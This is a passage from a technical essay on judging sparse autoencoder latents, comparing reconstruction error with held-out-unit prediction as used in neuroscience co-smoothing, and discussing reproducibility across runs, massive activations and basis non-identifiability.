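The curve is useful for comparing SAEs of the same size, but less so for SAEs of different sizes. A larger dictionary has more possible combinations of latents, so it can reach a lower error without having better latents. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of units.

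### New inputs and withheld units

Testing reconstruction on new text is not enough, because an autoencoder can pass the test by copying its input. It can do this with two latents for every unit, one that passes on positive values and one that passes on negative values. Such an autoencoder rebuilds every vector perfectly, including vectors from new text. But if we hide one unit by setting it to zero, the autoencoder outputs zero for that unit, whatever the true value was, because it has learned nothing about how the units are related.

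Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older way of summarising data, has the same problem in a less obvious form. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to the first, and so on. It rebuilds each vector from its first $k$ components. If the data have a mean of zero and $\mathbf{v}_c$ is the direction of component $c$, with length one, the error on any vector is

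$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 - \sum_{c=1}^{k} (\mathbf{v}_c \cdot \mathbf{x})^2$$

Each added component subtracts a square, which cannot be negative, from the reconstruction error. The error on new samples therefore never rises, even if the added components describe only noise in the training data. *Cross-Validation for Unsupervised Learning* (2009) attributes this problem to the lack of a separate target to predict when researchers hold out whole samples.

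Saccenti and Camacho (2015), in *On the use of the observation-wise k-fold operation in PCA cross-validation*, compare this with hiding some of the values inside each new sample. They set the hidden values to the mean, which is zero here, and let PCA rebuild them from the rest. For a single hidden unit $i$, their result reduces to

$$\text{prediction error} = (x_i - \hat{x}_i) + q_i\,x_i, \qquad q_i = \sum_{c=1}^{k} v_{c,i}^2$$

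The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error, with nothing hidden. The second is the part of the reconstruction that came from the unit's own value, which is no longer available. Adding components shrinks the first term but raises $q_i$ towards 1. The total error typically falls at first and then rises, and its lowest point indicates how many components to keep.

Two models can have the same reconstruction error but differ in how well they predict a hidden unit. Suppose 100 units always share the same value, and on some input that value is 2. A model with one component reconstructs all of them perfectly. Each unit contributes only a hundredth of its own reconstruction, so when one unit is hidden, the model predicts 1.98 for it. A model with all 100 components also reconstructs the units perfectly, but $q_i$ is 1, so it predicts zero for the hidden unit.

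### Cross-validation for matrix factorisations

Statisticians faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. Anyone who uses PCA, or another method that approximates a table of data as the product of two smaller tables, must decide how many components to keep. In 1978 Svante Wold proposed hiding entries scattered across the table and predicting them from the others. This requires a method for fitting components to a table with gaps, and there may be several equally good ways to fill them.

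Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, avoid the gaps by withholding a rectangular block. They extend a method that Ruben Gabriel published in 2002. With samples as rows and units as columns, they divide the table into four parts and predict $A$ from the other three:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} A & B \\ C & D \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A} = B\,\bigl(\hat{D}^{(k)}\bigr)^{+}\,C$$

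Here $\hat{D}^{(k)}$ is the best approximation to $D$ with $k$ components, and the plus sign denotes a generalised inverse, which exists even when an ordinary inverse does not. If $B = 2$, $C = 3$ and $D = 6$, the one-component prediction of $A$ is $2 \times 3 / 6 = 1$. This prediction is correct if the second row of the table is three times the first.

Co-smoothing divides a recording in the same way. $D$ contains the held-in neurons on training trials, $C$ the held-out neurons on training trials, $B$ the held-in neurons on test trials, and $A$ the held-out neurons on test trials, which the model has to predict. An ordinary SAE evaluation has no equivalent of $A$, because the encoder receives every unit on the test tokens.

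Owen and Perry tested the method on simulated tables whose true components they knew. In one experiment, they added noise to tables of 50 rows and 40 columns that had ten equally strong components. The ordinary error, between the reconstruction and the noisy table, kept falling as they added components, but the reconstruction with ten components was closest to the table without noise. An older method, which leaves out rows and columns separately, usually chose about 20 components, the most they allowed. Gabriel's method chose slightly more than ten.

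In tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns with 50 components, withholding half the rows and half the columns gave exactly 50 components in all ten simulations when the signal was as strong as the noise. When the signal was only a tenth as strong, the same method gave zero. This was the right number for recovering the signal, because the noise obscured every component and including them made the estimate worse. Withholding smaller blocks gave about 43 components, which was closer to the true number, but a worse estimate of the signal. The lowest prediction error therefore indicates how many components the data can support, which may be fewer than exist.

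Real data may not give such a clear minimum. For a table of gene activity in 133 kidney tissue samples, the error on withheld blocks fell quickly at first, then became almost flat, and was lowest at 41 components, while the ordinary error kept dropping.

The method can also miss narrow components. If a component affects only a few rows or columns, withholding them may leave no trace of it in the rest of the table. Owen and Perry regard this as useful when the component is probably noise, but it would be a drawback for SAEs, whose latents are supposed to be active on few tokens. Randomly rotating the rows and columns before the test spreads such components over the whole table, but the test then withholds mixtures of tokens and units.

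A language model's activations contain no measurement noise, so the error on withheld units need not start to rise for the same reason as in these simulations. But any part of a unit's activity that the other units do not reflect would have a similar effect, because no set of latents could predict it and latents devoted to it would improve only the reconstruction.

### What sparsity repairs

Sparsity rules out the simplest kind of copying. The copying autoencoder needs one active latent for every non-zero unit, or up to 2,304 for a layer of Gemma-2-2B, while a typical SAE has a few dozen to a few hundred active latents. The equation for a hidden unit also holds for an SAE if hiding the unit does not change which latents are active. Then $q_i$ is the sum, over the active latents, of the weight from the unit to the latent times the weight from the latent back to the unit. If each latent's encoder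 weights match its decoder direction and have length one, $q_i$ averages $K/n$ over the $n$ units, where $K$ is the number of active latents. For 80 active latents and 2,304 units, this rough estimate is about 0.035, so the average unit would contribute little to its own reconstruction.

On those assumptions, the average error in predicting a hidden unit should be only slightly higher than ordinary reconstruction error, but some units may be exceptions. A latent whose direction lies along a single unit copies that unit, and using a latent this way is worthwhile if the unit's values are very large. Withholding a quarter of the units, as neuroscientists do, would also remove much more of the encoder's information than withholding one.

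The assumption that the same latents stay active can also fail. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE with infinitely many latents, only one of which is active at a time. It can have a latent for every possible vector, so it reconstructs perfectly and is as sparse as possible, yet they call it "completely structure-less and uninteresting". If a researcher sets one unit to zero, the encoder copies that zero through its choice of latent, selecting a different one that matches the altered vector, and the decoder returns zero for the hidden unit. Real dictionaries are finite, but this kind of copying could become easier as they grow.

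Sparsity also doesn't help to separate features that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without further assumptions. One latent for a pair of these features reconstructs the activity as well as two would, with fewer active latents. It would also predict held-out units just as well, so prediction has the same limitation as reconstruction.

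### Large activations can hide errors

Variance explained gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and in many language models one direction dominates. At a few tokens, often including the first in the text, a few units take values far larger than the rest. These values, called massive activations, seem to have little to do with the content of the text. They help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied.

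An SAE can therefore score well by rebuilding this one component. If $w_1$ is the component's share of the variance, the total error is a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, only about 0.1 per cent of the variance lies outside the first component. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for this model explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left unexplained 33 per cent of the variance outside the first component. The total score therefore understated the error outside the first component by a factor of about 890.

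The effect on published SAEs depends on how their developers prepared the activations. Delisle and Tan found almost no difference between the total error and the error outside the first component for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the first component was typically about twice the total error. For Qwen Scope it was about 99 times the total, but its developers had removed extreme activations before training, and the difference nearly vanished when Delisle and Tan did the same. They recommend subtracting the first component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. With the same limit of 64 active latents, this reduced the error outside the first component by 33.9 per cent for Qwen-2.5-7B and by between 0.8 and 4.9 per cent for the other models. A test on withheld units that used raw squared error would need a similar correction,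 because a few units with very large values could otherwise determine most of the score.

A reconstruction with low error may also fail to preserve what a network needs for its task. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error does not directly measure whether a quantity of interest can still be predicted from the reconstruction. Gohil, Sheng and Feng (*ViSAEBench*, ICML 2026) trained 60 SAEs on five image models that processed the same pictures. Across the image models, reconstruction error and performance on later tasks diverged substantially, with a rank correlation of −0.70. They conclude that reconstruction error alone cannot be used to compare vision SAEs. Their result mainly concerns comparisons between image models, though, so reconstruction error could still be a fair guide for choosing between two SAEs for the same model.

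### Different dictionaries with the same error

Two SAEs can have similar reconstruction errors but contain different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

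Separate training runs of SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open model, shared 42 per cent of their latents. Runs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Many of the unmatched latents were still easy to interpret, so a single run probably misses latents that researchers would have found useful.

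Reconstruction also stops improving long before dictionaries from different runs become similar. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (ICML 2026), Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data. The average similarity between each latent and its closest match in another run kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73. Unrelated random dictionaries would score about 0.30 on this measure, because in a large dictionary every direction has a somewhat similar neighbour by chance. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) reports that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between runs is still within 1.5 per cent of the random level.

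Changing the amount of training data can also change the latents while barely affecting reconstruction. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, using the same number of training steps. Even 5 million tokens gave nearly the same reconstruction quality. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, however, only 2 per cent of the latents from the 5-million-token SAE closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did. Given what Paulo and Belrose found, two SAEs trained on the full data would probably not match completely either, so 29 per cent may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

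Delisle and Tan found that even the most important latents rarely reappeared in a second run. They ranked latents by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, on average about 47 of the top 50 had no match in the second run. In GPT-2, about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents would have had no match.

Massive activations seem to be the cause. One latent can rebuild the first principal component if it points in the same direction, and several can rebuild it together if each points partly along it and their other parts cancel out. An SAE that limits only the number of active latents doesn't favour any one solution, so each run finds a different combination. Zeroing one latent in the group upsets the cancellation, which makes that latent seem very important. A penalty on the latents' sizes favours a single well-aligned latent, because the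 group needs larger values to produce the same sum. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run with each type of SAE.

| Language model | First component's share of variance | Top 50 shared: fixed number of active latents | Top 50 shared: penalty on latent size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56.0% | 97.0% |
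| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5% | 97.0% |

In a direct test on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan added the penalty while keeping the limit on active latents. The shared fraction of the top 50 rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, but the error outside the first component fell only from 0.1394 to 0.1387. Even the corrected reconstruction score therefore barely reflected a large difference between the dictionaries.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and matched latents by a looser rule that compares only decoder directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing latents that nearly always reappeared damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing latents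 that almost never did. These results may be compatible with Delisle and Tan's, because the latents that share the first component make up only about 1 per cent of a dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random selections, in which so few latents would have little effect. Delisle and Tan also found that, across whole dictionaries, more important latents were slightly more reproducible.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents, as a group, occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, although their individual directions differed. The SAEs apparently divided that region in different ways. Predicting withheld units might not show which division is right, because a linear decoder can often make the same predictions from each. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*,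 argue that researchers should report agreement between runs as a standard measure alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

### The case for reconstruction loss

Reconstruction loss is still a useful test for lost information. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) gives the usual argument that if the decoder cannot reproduce the input, "something was lost". For example, reconstruction loss would show when a set of latents is sparse, easy to describe and good at predicting a few chosen units but omits most of what the language model computed.

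Reconstruction loss also takes little compute, and researchers can calculate it on millions of tokens while the SAE is training. It needs no labelled data, no second language model to write descriptions and no new decoder for withheld units. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed level of sparsity, it had a regular relationship with the rise in the language model's loss. Researchers can therefore use it in place of that measurement, which takes more compute, when SAEs differ only in size.

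Some alternatives to reconstruction error are much less stable. Chanin found substantial noise in several metrics of SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests. When Ghosh and colleagues increased the training data, reconstruction quality approached that of their largest run, while scores for interpretability and several kinds of intervention rose and fell without a clear pattern. In the vision study, reconstruction error was the only metric that depended mainly on the SAE's settings, and most of the others depended more on the image model. A researcher who wants to know whether a change to an SAE had any effect may therefore learn more from reconstruction error than from a measure closer to the real goal.

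## Whether good prediction means the latents are right

The argument for judging latents by held-out prediction has two premises. The first is that shared latents drive both the withheld units and the rest. The second is that a model can predict the withheld units accurately only if it has captured those latents. The conclusion is that an accurate model's latents are the true ones. Dabholkar and Barak cite fifteen papers that rely on this inference, including the one that introduced the Neural Latents Benchmark.

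The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. A model may capture the true latents and add others that correspond to nothing in the brain. It may also mix the true latents together, so that none of its latents matches a single true one.

### What accurate prediction implies

Let $\mathbf{z}^*$ be the true latents at some moment and $g^*$ the true map from latents to the firing rates of the held-out neurons. The model has its own latents $\hat{\mathbf{z}}$ and its own decoder $\hat g$. If its predicted rates are exactly right, then

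$$\hat g(\hat{\mathbf{z}}) = g^*(\mathbf{z}^*)$$

If different values of the true latents always produce different rates, we can undo $g^*$:

$$\mathbf{z}^* = (g^*)^{-1}\bigl(\hat g(\hat{\mathbf{z}})\bigr)$$

The model's latents therefore contain the true latents, in the sense that we can calculate the true ones from them. To calculate the model's latents from the true ones, we would have to undo $\hat g$ as well, and accurate prediction does not guarantee that we can. Suppose one true latent sets every neuron's rate. A model could infer that latent, add a second one that oscillates for no reason, and still predict perfectly by using a decoder that ignores the second.

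Containment itself depends on the condition about $g^*$. If two values of the true latents produce the same rates in the held-out neurons, a model can predict those neurons perfectly without distinguishing the two values.

Poor prediction does not always show that a model is wrong, either. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting point grows quickly, so even a model with the correct rules can soon give predictions far from the data. Capobianco, Chialva and Rotstein (2026), in *Data-Based Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, show two simulations of the same chaotic circuit that follow very different paths but spend similar amounts of time at each value. They also warn of degeneracy, in which different systems fit the same data equally well.

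### Students with more states than their teacher

Dabholkar and Barak tested the containment argument with hidden Markov models, using simulated data whose true latents they knew. A hidden Markov model is always in one of a fixed number of states and jumps between them at random, with set probabilities. In each state, every neuron has its own probability of firing. They called the model that generated the data the teacher, and the models they fitted to the data students.

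The teacher had four states and nearly always moved through them in the same cycle. It generated 2,000 training trials and 100 test trials of ten time steps each, with 20 held-in and 50 held-out neurons. Dabholkar and Barak trained 400 students, each with 4 to 15 states. A student's latents were the probabilities it assigned to its states at each time step, based on the held-in neurons' activity over the whole trial. They calculated the teacher's latents the same way.

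They then fitted one regression from each student's latents to the teacher's and another from the teacher's to the student's. All 400 students had high co-smoothing scores, and larger students tended to do slightly better. The error in recovering the teacher's latents from the student's was low, varied little, and closely followed the co-smoothing score. The error in recovering the student's latents from the teacher's varied widely and had little relation to the score. A high co-smoothing score therefore showed that a student contained the teacher's latents, but not how much else it contained.

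Two of the students show how this can happen. One had ten states but started every trial in a cycle of four and rarely visited the others. Another had eight states, including a similar cycle, but it often started outside the cycle and also left it. A neuroscientist studying the second student would see paths into and out of the cycle that the teacher does not have. These paths didn't affect its predictions because neurons had the same firing probabilities in the extra states as in the corresponding states of the cycle.

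### Few-shot co-smoothing

The extra states do make it harder to learn a new decoder from little data, and few-shot co-smoothing measures this effect. Dabholkar and Barak freeze the trained encoder and set aside another group of neurons. They fit a new decoder from the latents to those neurons on only $k$ trials, then score its predictions on the test trials in bits per spike, as in ordinary co-smoothing. The score depends heavily on which $k$ trials they use, so they average it over many such subsets.

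A small example shows why extra states make the decoder's estimates less accurate. Suppose a neuron fires with the same probability $B$ in each of two time steps. The good student uses one state for both steps, while the bad student uses a different state for each. If the neuron fires $C_1$ times in the first step and $C_2$ times in the second over $k$ trials, the good student's decoder estimates $B$ as $(C_1 + C_2)/2k$. The bad student's decoder makes two separate estimates, $C_1/k$ and $C_2/k$. All these estimates are right on average, but each of the bad student's has twice the variance because it uses half as many observations.

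An estimate that is off by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the expected log-likelihood of one time step by about $\delta^2 / 2B(1-B)$. The average of $\delta^2$ is the variance of the estimate, so over the two steps the expected losses are

$$\text{good: } 2 \cdot \frac{1}{2B(1-B)} \cdot \frac{B(1-B)}{2k} = \frac{1}{2k}, \qquad \text{bad: } 2 \cdot \frac{1}{2B(1-B)} \cdot \frac{B(1-B)}{k} = \frac{1}{k}$$

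The probability $B$ cancels, and the bad student's loss is twice as large. With 6 trials, the losses are about 0.083 and 0.167. With 2,000 trials, they are 0.00025 and 0.0005, a difference that would be very hard to detect. Ordinary co-smoothing has this problem because its decoder learns from the whole training set.

The simulated students behaved as this calculation predicts. Dabholkar and Barak selected students whose co-smoothing scores were no more than 0.001 below the teacher's, and trained each new decoder on 6 trials. Students with higher few-shot scores had fewer extraneous latents, as measured by the error in recovering the student's latents from the teacher's. Making ordinary co-smoothing harder, by reducing the held-in neurons from 20 to 5, lowered the scores, but they still did not separate good students from bad ones.

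Dabholkar and Barak also analysed linear regression from one true latent and many dimensions of pure noise, where the advantage of few trials takes a different form. The size of the noise affects the error only when there are fewer trials than latents. With more trials than latents, each additional noise dimension still makes the estimates less precise, whatever its size. They recommend using few-shot co-smoothing together with the ordinary score, since a model could avoid extraneous latents by leaving out real ones.

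### Comparing models when the truth is unknown

Real recordings have no teacher, so Dabholkar and Barak compared models with one another. They trained 200 versions of LFADS and 120 of STNDT, Le and Shlizerman's transformer, on the MC_Maze recordings of a reaching monkey, and kept the models of each type whose co-smoothing scores were close to the best. Then they used linear regression to predict each model's latents from every other model's, a method they call cross-decoding.

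If all these models predict well, they should all contain the true latents, but their extraneous latents may differ. A model with fewer extraneous latents should therefore be easier to decode from the others. The average error in decoding a model from all the others then serves as an estimate of how extraneous its latents are. Dabholkar and Barak could check this estimate on the simulated students, where it agreed with the true measure even better than the few-shot score did.

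On the monkey data, models with higher few-shot scores were easier to decode, for both LFADS and STNDT. Ordinary co-smoothing scores were not related to decodability in this way. The LFADS models with the lowest and highest cross-decoding errors had nearly the same co-smoothing scores, 0.3647 and 0.3643.

Cross-decoding can miss an extraneous latent that all the models share, perhaps because their designs are similar or because the recording contains an artefact. Dabholkar and Barak partly address the problem of similar designs by pooling two types of model, 75 LFADS and 40 STNDT. Models that were hard to decode from others of their own type also tended to be hard to decode from models of the other type. But models with different designs could still reproduce the same artefact if they were trained on the same recording. The method also requires a large set of trained models, and a model's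 result depends on which others are in the set.

The evidence from real recordings has other limits. It comes from one dataset, and the number of trials is difficult to choose. With 32 or fewer, the few-shot predictions on the monkey data were worse than using each neuron's mean rate, so Dabholkar and Barak used 128, about 7 per cent of the training trials. They chose this number and the strength of the decoder's penalty on large weights because these settings separated the models they had. A researcher with a new recording would have to choose again, without knowing which choice ranks the models most accurately. Dabholkar and Barak also fitted the few-shot decoders to the same held-out neurons that the models had been trained to predict, to keep their results comparable with the benchmark. The simulations are stronger evidence that few-shot scores detect extraneous latents, while the monkey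 data show that the method can be applied to large networks.

### When extra latents improve prediction

In the simplest case, an extraneous latent doesn't change the score. But it can also raise the score, and then choosing the best predictor would favour models with extraneous latents. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* (Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues, 2023) traces this problem to decoders that allow latents to change without changing the predicted rates. A decoder is injective if different latents always give different rates. Containment does not settle whether $\hat g$ meets this condition.

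Versteeg and colleagues compared three models that learn a rule for how the latents change over time but have different decoders. One has a linear decoder, one (MLP-NODE) has an ordinary small neural network, and one (ODIN) has an approximately injective network. ODIN's decoder turns latents into rates through a series of small steps that it can also run backwards. The simulated data came from 12 neurons driven by a chaotic system with three latents. To look for invented latents, they regressed each model's latents on the true ones and reported the share of variance in the model's latents that the true ones explained, which they call State $R^2$.

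With the correct number of latents, State $R^2$ was 0.93 for ODIN, 0.89 for MLP-NODE and 0.70 for the linear decoder. With more than three latents, MLP-NODE's score dropped quickly, while ODIN's stayed high. In a separate experiment with a linear decoder and ten latents, about six dimensions had no effect on the predicted rates, yet models with more than three latents gave the best predictions. Such dimensions can still help a model because they influence how its other latents change.

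The true number of latents in the MC_Maze recordings is unknown. ODIN with 10 latents scored 0.333 on co-smoothing, against 0.287 for the linear decoder with 25 latents and 0.237 for AutoLFADS with 10. MLP-NODE scored about the same as ODIN, although the simulations suggest its latents would be much less reliable if it had too many. AutoLFADS with 100 latents scored higher than ODIN. A researcher using only this score would have chosen AutoLFADS with 100 latents and would have had no reason to prefer ODIN to MLP-NODE.

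A chaotic system does not perform a task, so it may be a poor substitute for a brain. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) instead uses artificial networks trained on tasks such as remembering three bits or moving a simulated arm, with spikes generated from the networks' internal activity. Researchers can fit a latent variable model to the spikes and compare its latents with those of the network that produced them. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) is an expanded version with five tasks.

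One of the five networks imitates a form of memory that may exist in the hippocampus. It remembers a stimulus through the timing of its activity relative to a background rhythm. As the researchers gave LFADS more latents, the $R^2$ of its predicted firing rates rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but State $R^2$ fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Although the fall was small, LFADS's latents misleadingly suggested that the network stored the memory in its average firing rates rather than in the timing of its activity.

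The error in these tests comes from treating accurate firing rates as proof of accurate latents. Co-smoothing itself measured prediction well in the three-bit memory task. Versteeg and colleagues trained 35 models with between 2 and 64 latents and found that co-smoothing closely followed accuracy on the true firing rates, which a neuroscientist would not know.

Cycle-consistency is one check that does not need the true latents. Researchers try to recover a model's latents from its own predicted rates. If they can't, some of the latents have little or no effect on the predictions. A high score doesn't rule out latents that are absent from the real system, since such a latent may still be recoverable if it changes the rates very slightly. An undergraduate thesis, *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), found both State $R^2$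 and cycle-consistency reliable only for models with few latents.

An SAE's decoder cannot be injective in the ordinary sense. If it maps 73,728 latents linearly to 2,304 units, many changes to the latents must leave the units unchanged. Only sparsity can prevent this, by ruling out most combinations of latents.

### Planetary orbits

The Transmitter's commentary on prediction without understanding drew on *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), in which Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The transformer learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on new solar systems.

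Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to output the gravitational force on a planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated this with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the forces the model predicted. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of simulated solar systems, and three of the five formulas left out the distance to the sun. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

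They also tested models that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. After further training to reconstruct the board, a model often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the set of legal moves right. A model can predict legal moves without even containing the full state of the game, because it doesn't need to distinguish between different boards that allow the same next moves.

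It is less clear whether the orbit result shows a general problem with prediction. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were adjacent, but it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave a transformer continuous coordinates, added noise in training to make it more stable, and varied how many past positions it could use. They then tested how well a linear regression could read two kinds of quantity from the transformer's internal activity.

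| Past positions available | Gravitational force ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given two past positions, the model calculated something close to Newton's gravitational force. Given a hundred, it seemed to fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue it, as Kepler might have done. This predicted more accurately because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two by prediction error would therefore favour Kepler's description over the law that generated the data.

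Both descriptions are correct for a single planet, since elliptical orbits follow from Newton's law. Their predictions would differ if the paths were not ellipses, and Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based model would still predict accurately. Held-out data of the same kind as the training data cannot test this. The analogy with co-smoothing is imperfect because the orbit models predicted later positions, not held-out units, and Vafa and colleagues' test measured how a model adapted to a new task.

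### The basis problem

Even if a model has no extraneous latents, prediction may not determine which individual latents it should have. Suppose the decoder is a matrix $W$ that researchers fit freely to the held-out units. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$W\mathbf{z} = (W A^{-1})(A\mathbf{z})$$

The latents $A\mathbf{z}$ predict exactly as well as $\mathbf{z}$, because the fitted decoder can undo $A$. The score therefore depends on the space that the latents span but not on the basis, the set of directions used to describe that space.

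For example, suppose latent $a$ is active on French text and latent $b$ on computer code, and we replace them with their sum $s = a + b$ and difference $d = a - b$. A held-out unit with the value $3a + b$ is also equal to $2s + d$, so the two pairs predict it equally well. But $s$ is active on both French and code, so a researcher who tried to label it would find two unrelated topics.

The comparisons with known latents in this section have the same limitation. State $R^2$ measures how well a regression predicts the model's latents from the true ones, so it is also the same for $\mathbf{z}$ and $A\mathbf{z}$. The regressions used for cross-decoding allow one model's latents to be mixtures of another's. These tests can therefore show that a model has the right latent space, but not that its individual latents are the right ones.

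This is often enough for neuroscientists, who tend to study the path a whole population's activity follows, or the fixed points where it comes to rest. An invertible linear change can stretch or tilt the path but does not change the number of fixed points or whether nearby activity moves towards them. Versteeg and colleagues call the search for a unique latent system "futile" because many combinations of latents and decoders are equivalent, so they look for a simple one instead.

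Interpretability researchers need the right directions as well as the right space, because they describe each SAE latent separately and remove or amplify latents one at a time. They already know the space of a layer's activations and train an SAE to find meaningful directions within it. Dictionaries from different training runs can differ considerably at nearly the same reconstruction error, so choosing the directions is also a practical problem. A prediction score with a free linear decoder would not help researchers choose them.

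### Ways to choose between bases

One reply is to restrict the decoder so that it predicts each held-out unit from only a few latents. If one unit equals $a$ and another equals $b$, predicting each unit takes one weight with $a$ and $b$ but two with $s$ and $d$, so a sparse decoder would favour $a$ and $b$. If the units instead equal $a + b$ and $a - b$, it would favour $s$ and $d$. The restriction therefore helps only if each unit depends on few of the true latents.

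That assumption is doubtful for language models, because under superposition each unit helps represent many features. A sparse decoder would favor latents that line up with individual units. The restriction makes more sense when the target is a labelled concept, such as whether a text is in French, because a good dictionary might have a single latent for that concept.

Few-shot decoders can give lower scores to latents that are harder to learn from, but whether this solves the problem depends on how researchers fit the decoders. With ordinary least squares, $\mathbf{z}$ and $A\mathbf{z}$ give the same predictions whenever there are more trials than latents. For the monkey data, Dabholkar and Barak used a regression that penalises the sum of squared weights. This penalty makes a difference if $A$ stretches some latents more than others, but not if $A$ is a rotation, because rotating the weights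 leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. Dividing $s$ and $d$ by $\sqrt{2}$ makes them a rotation of $a$ and $b$ (with one sign flipped), so their few-shot scores would equal those of $a$ and $b$.

A few-shot decoder that also prefers to use few latents would distinguish the original latents from a rotation of them. In 2004 Andrew Ng proved that, with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, the number of examples a classifier needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs. For methods unaffected by rotating the inputs, it can grow at least linearly. If a concept depends on one or two latents in a dictionary of thousands, a decoder with this penalty could learn it from few examples, but it would lose this advantage after a rotation that spread the concept over all the latents. The few-shot test would then favor a basis in which the chosen targets involve few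 latents, so its result would depend on the choice of targets.

Requiring an injective decoder does not help here. It rules out latents that have no effect on the rates, but if $\hat g$ is injective for $\mathbf{z}$, the corresponding decoder for $A\mathbf{z}$ is injective too.

Statisticians have also proved theorems about when latents are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to trivial changes such as their order and scale. In 1994 Pierre Comon showed that independent latents are identifiable from linear mixtures of them if at most one latent is Gaussian (bell-shaped). Multiple Gaussian latents cannot be identified because rotating independent Gaussians of equal variance produces independent Gaussians again. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that if the decoder can be any nonlinear function, instead of only a linear one, independence alone leaves infinitely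 many solutions.

A 2015 theorem by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer is closer to the case of SAEs. It assumes that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ directions from a dictionary, and that no two different combinations of $K$ directions give the same vector. With enough varied data, any other dictionary of the same size that also rebuilds every vector from at most $K$ directions must contain the same directions, apart from order and scale. The second assumption requires every set of $2K$ directions to be linearly independent, which is possible with 80 active latents and 2,304 units because 160 is far below 2,304.

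Real SAEs do not meet the theorem's other conditions. They leave a substantial reconstruction error, while the theorem assumes none. Nobody knows the correct dictionary size or the correct $K$. Some features may always occur together, and then no amount of text would provide the variety the theorem requires. Even if the correct dictionary is the only exact solution, training may not find it.

None of these theorems involves withholding units. Independence or sparsity selects the basis, and many other bases can also predict withheld units accurately. A poor prediction is more informative, because if one dictionary predicts withheld units much worse than another on the same layer, with decoders fitted in the same way on ample data, its latents lack information that the visible units contain about the withheld ones.

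## A held-out-unit test for sparse autoencoder latents

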